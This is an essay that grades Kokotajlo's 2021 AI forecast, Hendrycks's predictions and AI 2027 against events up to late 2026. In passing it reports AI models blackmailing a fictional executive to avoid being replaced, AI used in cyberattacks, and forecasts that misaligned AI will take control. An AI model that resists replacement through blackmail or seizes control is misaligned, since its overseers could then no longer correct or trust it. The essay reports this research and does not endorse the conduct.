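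Spicer had found seven wrong claims and nine doubtful ones by then, so "all right" is an exaggeration even with the exceptions. Alexander was also introducing *AI 2027*, a sequel he had helped to write, which readers will take more seriously if the 2021 story looks accurate. The sequel's summary, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

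Alexander's test of reading the post without its date is vulnerable to hindsight. A reader who knows about ChatGPT will match it to "the hype is insane now" without considering what else would have fitted that sentence. Spicer's difficulty scores have a similar problem, because he had to decide in 2025 what experts had agreed on in 2021. He also scored correctness alone and quickly. When o3-mini graded the claims for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from his by 0.75 on average, on a scale that only goes up to 2, largely because the model could not search the web and its knowledge stopped in October 2023.

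Selection is another reason for doubt, because the workshop produced many vignettes and this is the one people remember. If twenty people each wrote a story with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If readers had picked out the most accurate vignette in 2025, its accuracy would be weak evidence of its author's skill. But this vignette was already the best known long before anyone could check most of it. LessWrong's moderators featured the post, and Shah summarised it in his newsletter within a week of publication. Its later accuracy has certainly added to its fame. Selection is a bigger problem for anyone who cites the story as evidence that vignettes in general make good forecasts.

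In 2025, the LessWrong commenter Thane Ruthenis wrote that he found *What 2026 looks like* surprisingly prescient and could not have written it in 2021. *AI 2027* seemed quite ordinary to him, a summary of what well-informed people already expected. He wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the earlier story just as ordinary. If so, Kokotajlo's advantage came from paying attention to language models when few others did, and it should shrink now that many more people follow them.

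Kokotajlo largely agreed about 2021, saying that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that the story seemed about right. He added that the best way he knew to make unusually good predictions was to look at the right things before others did and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. This is a good defence of the method, but it also means that some of the credit belongs to a view he shared with people inside the AI companies. That is consistent with the claims he got right being only modestly difficult.

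### Hendrycks's half-hour list

The comments on Kokotajlo's post include twenty predictions that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote in half an hour. They are some direct evidence of what another informed person expected, though he warned readers not to take any of them too seriously. Eight are fairly easy to check and can be graded on Spicer's correctness scale.

| Year on the list | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
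|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Research models start using browsers and other tools | OpenAI demonstrated a model that used a browser in December 2021, and others followed | 2 |
| 2023 | Models can pass the multistate bar exam | GPT-4 passed in early 2023 | 2 |
| 2023 | Dense models reach about 10 trillion parameters | No developer announced one of anything like this size that year | 0 |
| 2023 | Elon Musk returns to building advanced AI | Musk founded xAI in 2023 | 2 |
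| 2024 | The best models score only about 40% on MATH | OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% | 0 |
| 2024 | Image classifiers exceed 85% accuracy under a standard attack | The best reached about 75% | 0 |
| 2025 | AI forecasters become competitive on sites such as Metaculus | An AI system came eighth in the site's summer 2025 tournament | 2 |
| 2026 | AI makes cyberattacks so much worse that they cause global turmoil | AI became a powerful hacking tool, but the turmoil did not follow | 1 |

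The bar exam prediction held up well. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the exam in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). The model scored 50.3%, as Reason reported, where guessing would give 25%. Bommarito and Katz expected a language model to pass soon, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) appeared four months later.

Kokotajlo was right to object that Hendrycks expected models to grow too quickly. A dense model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it trains on. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. With 10 trillion parameters, the same compute would have covered only this much text:

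2.1×10²⁵ / (6 × 10¹³) = 3.5×10¹¹ tokens

That is 350 billion tokens, barely more than GPT-3 had seen. Developers got better results from smaller models and more text.

Hendrycks's worst miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems he had helped create. He expected the best models to solve only about 40% of them in 2024, even with search methods added, but Google's Minerva passed 50% in June 2022. He overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist small, deliberate changes that cause them to misidentify images. He expected a clear improvement by 2024, yet *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still includes resistance to such attacks among the problems that researchers have not fully solved.

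The 2026 entry is half right. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, the computer scientist cited the use of Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. He thought AI's usefulness to hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. This is close to what Hendrycks described, apart from the global instability.

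The eight scores average 1.1, a little below the 1.34 that Spicer gave Kokotajlo's claims, but the gap is too small to mean much with so few items. Hendrycks also gave exact thresholds, which are easier to get wrong than a remark about hype, and two of his eight items concern years that Spicer did not grade. However, he wrote his list after reading Kokotajlo's story, so it is not independent evidence of what experts believed. Still, the list suggests that someone who knew the field well could make several good predictions in half an hour. Kokotajlo's story took much longer to write, but unlike the list, it explained how one development would lead to the next.

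## How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 held up

Spicer's grading stopped at 2024, but two later reviews cover the rest of the story. Kokotajlo went through it in early 2026 with Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo sorted the predictions by subject and concluded that the technical ones had held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones had not. That is broadly right, although some of the technical predictions came true in ways Kokotajlo did not expect.

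### Agents without games

The story's shift from bigger models to bureaucracies that run for longer fits what happened in 2025 well. The leading companies sold models that reasoned at length before answering, and agents that could search the web or edit a program on their own. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that no leading company had used substantially more compute for a training run than OpenAI had for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies reveal little about their training runs.

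Kokotajlo was wrong about which tasks developers would use to train language models. He expected games, beginning with Diplomacy, and told Collier that this prediction was "totally wrong". Companies instead gave their models mathematics problems, programming tasks and web research, and used reinforcement learning to reward success. A computer can easily check many of those answers, and customers will pay for the skills. The story was still right about the general method, which was to train language models to get things done through reinforcement learning.

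AI became good at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in the story. Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system, much as Kokotajlo had imagined. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Kokotajlo considers this "kind of cheating", because the other players didn't know they were facing an AI. As he remembers it, Meta kept Cicero anonymous because players who knew might have talked it into giving up all its resources. A human expert has to win without that protection, so Cicero only partly fulfils the prediction. In the story, Diplomacy AI also leads to general assistants, which Cicero did not. In his 2022 review of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo noted that the method was less general than he had expected.

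Much as in the story, safety researchers in 2025 often built situations in which a model could gain by doing something treacherous, and then argued about the results. Anthropic, for example, found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Kokotajlo briefly tried his own control experiment and mostly got ChatGPT to say that Islam is true, but it took a lot of coaxing. An alarming answer is stronger evidence when a model gives it with little prompting. The smaller prediction of a popular LessWrong post written mostly by an AI in 2025 probably failed, since neither Kokotajlo nor Collier could recall one.

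### More than a billion users

In the story's 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. That number was bold in 2021 but turned out to be too low. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and later put the figure at 1.2 billion (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 2026). Google's Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added.

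Kokotajlo also wrote that AI assistants would finally do serious economic work in 2026, and in programming they clearly do. How much they help is less clear. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an April survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. An earlier study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured a speed-up of only 4% to 20%. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might stop them using it. Anthropic's employees, on the other hand, have reasons to overestimate, but even a speed-up well below their estimate would fit Kokotajlo's story.

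People were slower to start using AI agents for errands such as buying a USB stick. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an announcement that showed it booking a trip, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that such agents struggled to attract users that year.

The AI friend that plays video games with the user and chats about them did not become a major product either. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done a rough calculation. To follow most games, an AI has to process a constant stream of images, which is very expensive, and OpenAI would not earn much more by letting ChatGPT play Minecraft with people. The models also still had room to improve at playing games. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected that AI would be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the following year, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do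 next* (Patel, 2026).

### New ideas

The story's largest technical error was to underestimate AI's ability to do research. In the story's version of 2025, models are not smart enough to produce particularly helpful new ideas about alignment. As a general view of AI, this was already a little pessimistic in 2025. That May, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had needed since 1969.

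The gap grew much wider in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was about sixteen times the pace of the earlier record, four in a year. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

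The mathematical results don't show that AI has good ideas about alignment, because such ideas are harder to check than proofs, and researchers may disagree for years about whether they are any good. But Kokotajlo's explanation was that the models weren't intelligent enough, and by 2026 that was no longer plausible. A reader who fully believed the story would have expected the AI of December 2026 to be useful for office work but to contribute very little to science.

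### Propaganda and the divided internet

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Some of it appeared, but less than he had feared, and the internet did not divide into the story's four territories. The closest event was Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, but many left-wing users stayed there, and the split between X and its rival Bluesky was much smaller than the one in the story. Conservatives did get their own social networks, such as Gab and Truth Social, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that this did not require AI.

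Part of the explanation is political. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to moderate their sites accordingly. Kokotajlo predicted that this would continue and that conservatives would react against it. Instead, some companies moved towards Donald Trump and others became more neutral.

There may also be a technical explanation. Collier argued that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions because they learn from similar texts. A Chinese developer had told her that the party line was a crude outer layer. xAI, Musk's AI company, has tried to make its chatbot Grok less liberal, with limited success. Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would give the model only a very slight tilt, which outsiders would struggle to detect. He doubted that any company was doing this, because no whistleblower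 had reported it. A company would also have to measure whether each user's opinion had changed before it could reward the model for changing it.

In experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Kokotajlo was therefore right that AI would become a powerful persuader, though these results don't show how much AI has persuaded people outside experiments.

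The story, however, relies heavily on gentle nudges that people don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of one economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

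This is a serious problem for the story's mechanism, but it doesn't rule it out. One percentage point could matter if a company with a billion users pushed them all the same way, and a chatbot trained on years of data about what changes people's minds might do better. Kokotajlo said the effect of AI propaganda could be close to nothing, or it could be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. The experiment makes a large, unnoticed effect less likely, because covert persuasion, the kind that would go unnoticed, barely worked.

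Political campaigns have started to use AI. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, Nieman Lab (2026) reported that this spending on the November midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which puts the 2024 figure below about $62,000. In the story, campaigns already rely heavily on AI persuasion before the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris wins. Even the 2026 spending only weakly supports the prediction, because many of the ads used AI for ordinary purposes such as replacing stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Spending also doesn't measure how many voters changed their minds.

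### What chatbots say about themselves

Nardo's list of successful predictions is mostly technical, but it includes the prediction that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies shaped what they said. That prediction is at least as much about culture and business as about technology, and Kokotajlo himself called it partly right and partly wrong.

He expected companies to start with flat denials and then find that users wanted more interesting answers. They did start that way, and several have since moved on. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to treat AI consciousness as an open question. This resembles the compromise in the story, where chatbots first warn users that the subject is speculative. Anthropic avoids training its model Claude to deny having feelings, because the denial might be false or become false later.

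The major chatbots do not routinely complain about an unjust system or wish for a luxurious utopia shared with humans. The nearest thing to chatbot class consciousness was "spiralism" in the summer of 2025, when some chatbots began talking mystically about spirals and their own awakening, and users spread it online. Kokotajlo took some credit for predicting that people would look for alternatives to the companies' official answers, but less for what happened next, because he had not foreseen that these conversations would enter the training data and reinforce the behaviour in later models.

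He also thought he had put too much weight on market forces. Collier argued that Claude and Grok got their personalities from their developers' convictions. Collier also argued that Anthropic competes mainly for business customers and programmers, who may not choose a model for its views on consciousness.

Later events support her. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that they are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he later called protecting their welfare "very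 dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

In the story, users encourage chatbots to talk about their suffering, and companies try to restrain the chatbots. The actual dispute is between companies, and neither side's argument depends on keeping users entertained. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbot suffering would become a public controversy that nobody could settle.

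### Cars, chips and economic growth

Kokotajlo reminded Collier that he had also predicted no self-driving cars, as evidence that he had not generally overestimated progress in the physical world. But *What 2026 looks like* includes the line under 2023, where such cars "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". By April 2025, Alphabet's Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars. These cars still served only certain cities, so the prediction was reasonable for most of the world, but it was too pessimistic as a forecast extending to 2026.

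In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 and returns in 2026 as demand surges. There was a shortage in 2026, but Collier observed that it had never really gone away and was especially bad for the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build factories, but he was right that demand would surge. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes much of a 103% rise in Google's cloud revenue over the year to businesses buying AI computing and services.

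Kokotajlo predicted that AI products would not have accelerated world economic growth by 2026. He now thinks this may have been slightly too cautious, but that depends on whether one counts investment in AI or only its effect on productivity. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the United States in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4% of the economy. This reflects spending on data centres more than workers getting more done with AI, and it overstates the benefit to the United States because much of the equipment came from abroad. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year, the same as its estimate for 2025. Final figures for 2026 are not available yet, but the original prediction looks right.

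### *AI 2027* and the years ahead

Kokotajlo used the method again with a team, the AI Futures Project, and presented *AI 2027* (2025) as the continuation he had failed to write in 2021. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote a complete draft one period at a time, then threw it away and started again. They later added a more hopeful, branching ending. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for advanced AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

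Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026. They estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, though they considered that a worse measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

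At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take about 51. The scenario's 2027 events would then happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, more data raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which would move those events to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70% to 90%.

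The political predictions in *AI 2027* have held up less well, as did those in the 2021 story. Nardo notes that the scenario predicted China would bring its AI laboratories and computing together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* was easier to write than his first story because it covered fewer years, but harder because it included more technological changes, among them large teams of AI agents, models that keep learning after training and AI that rapidly improves itself.

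In November 2026, new evidence made the authors expect those changes sooner. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number:

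2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

That would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though the scenario's other measures were behind schedule. But METR considered a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. By the same calculation, AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4, so the five-month lead is very uncertain. The authors' own model had also done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November.

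All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of this in 2027 not far below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The main disagreement was over whether AI can keep accelerating its own development without a large increase in computing power.

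Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Unless companies slow down substantially, he expects misaligned AI to be in control within a couple of years. In the draft he abandoned in 2021, the takeover also came in 2027.
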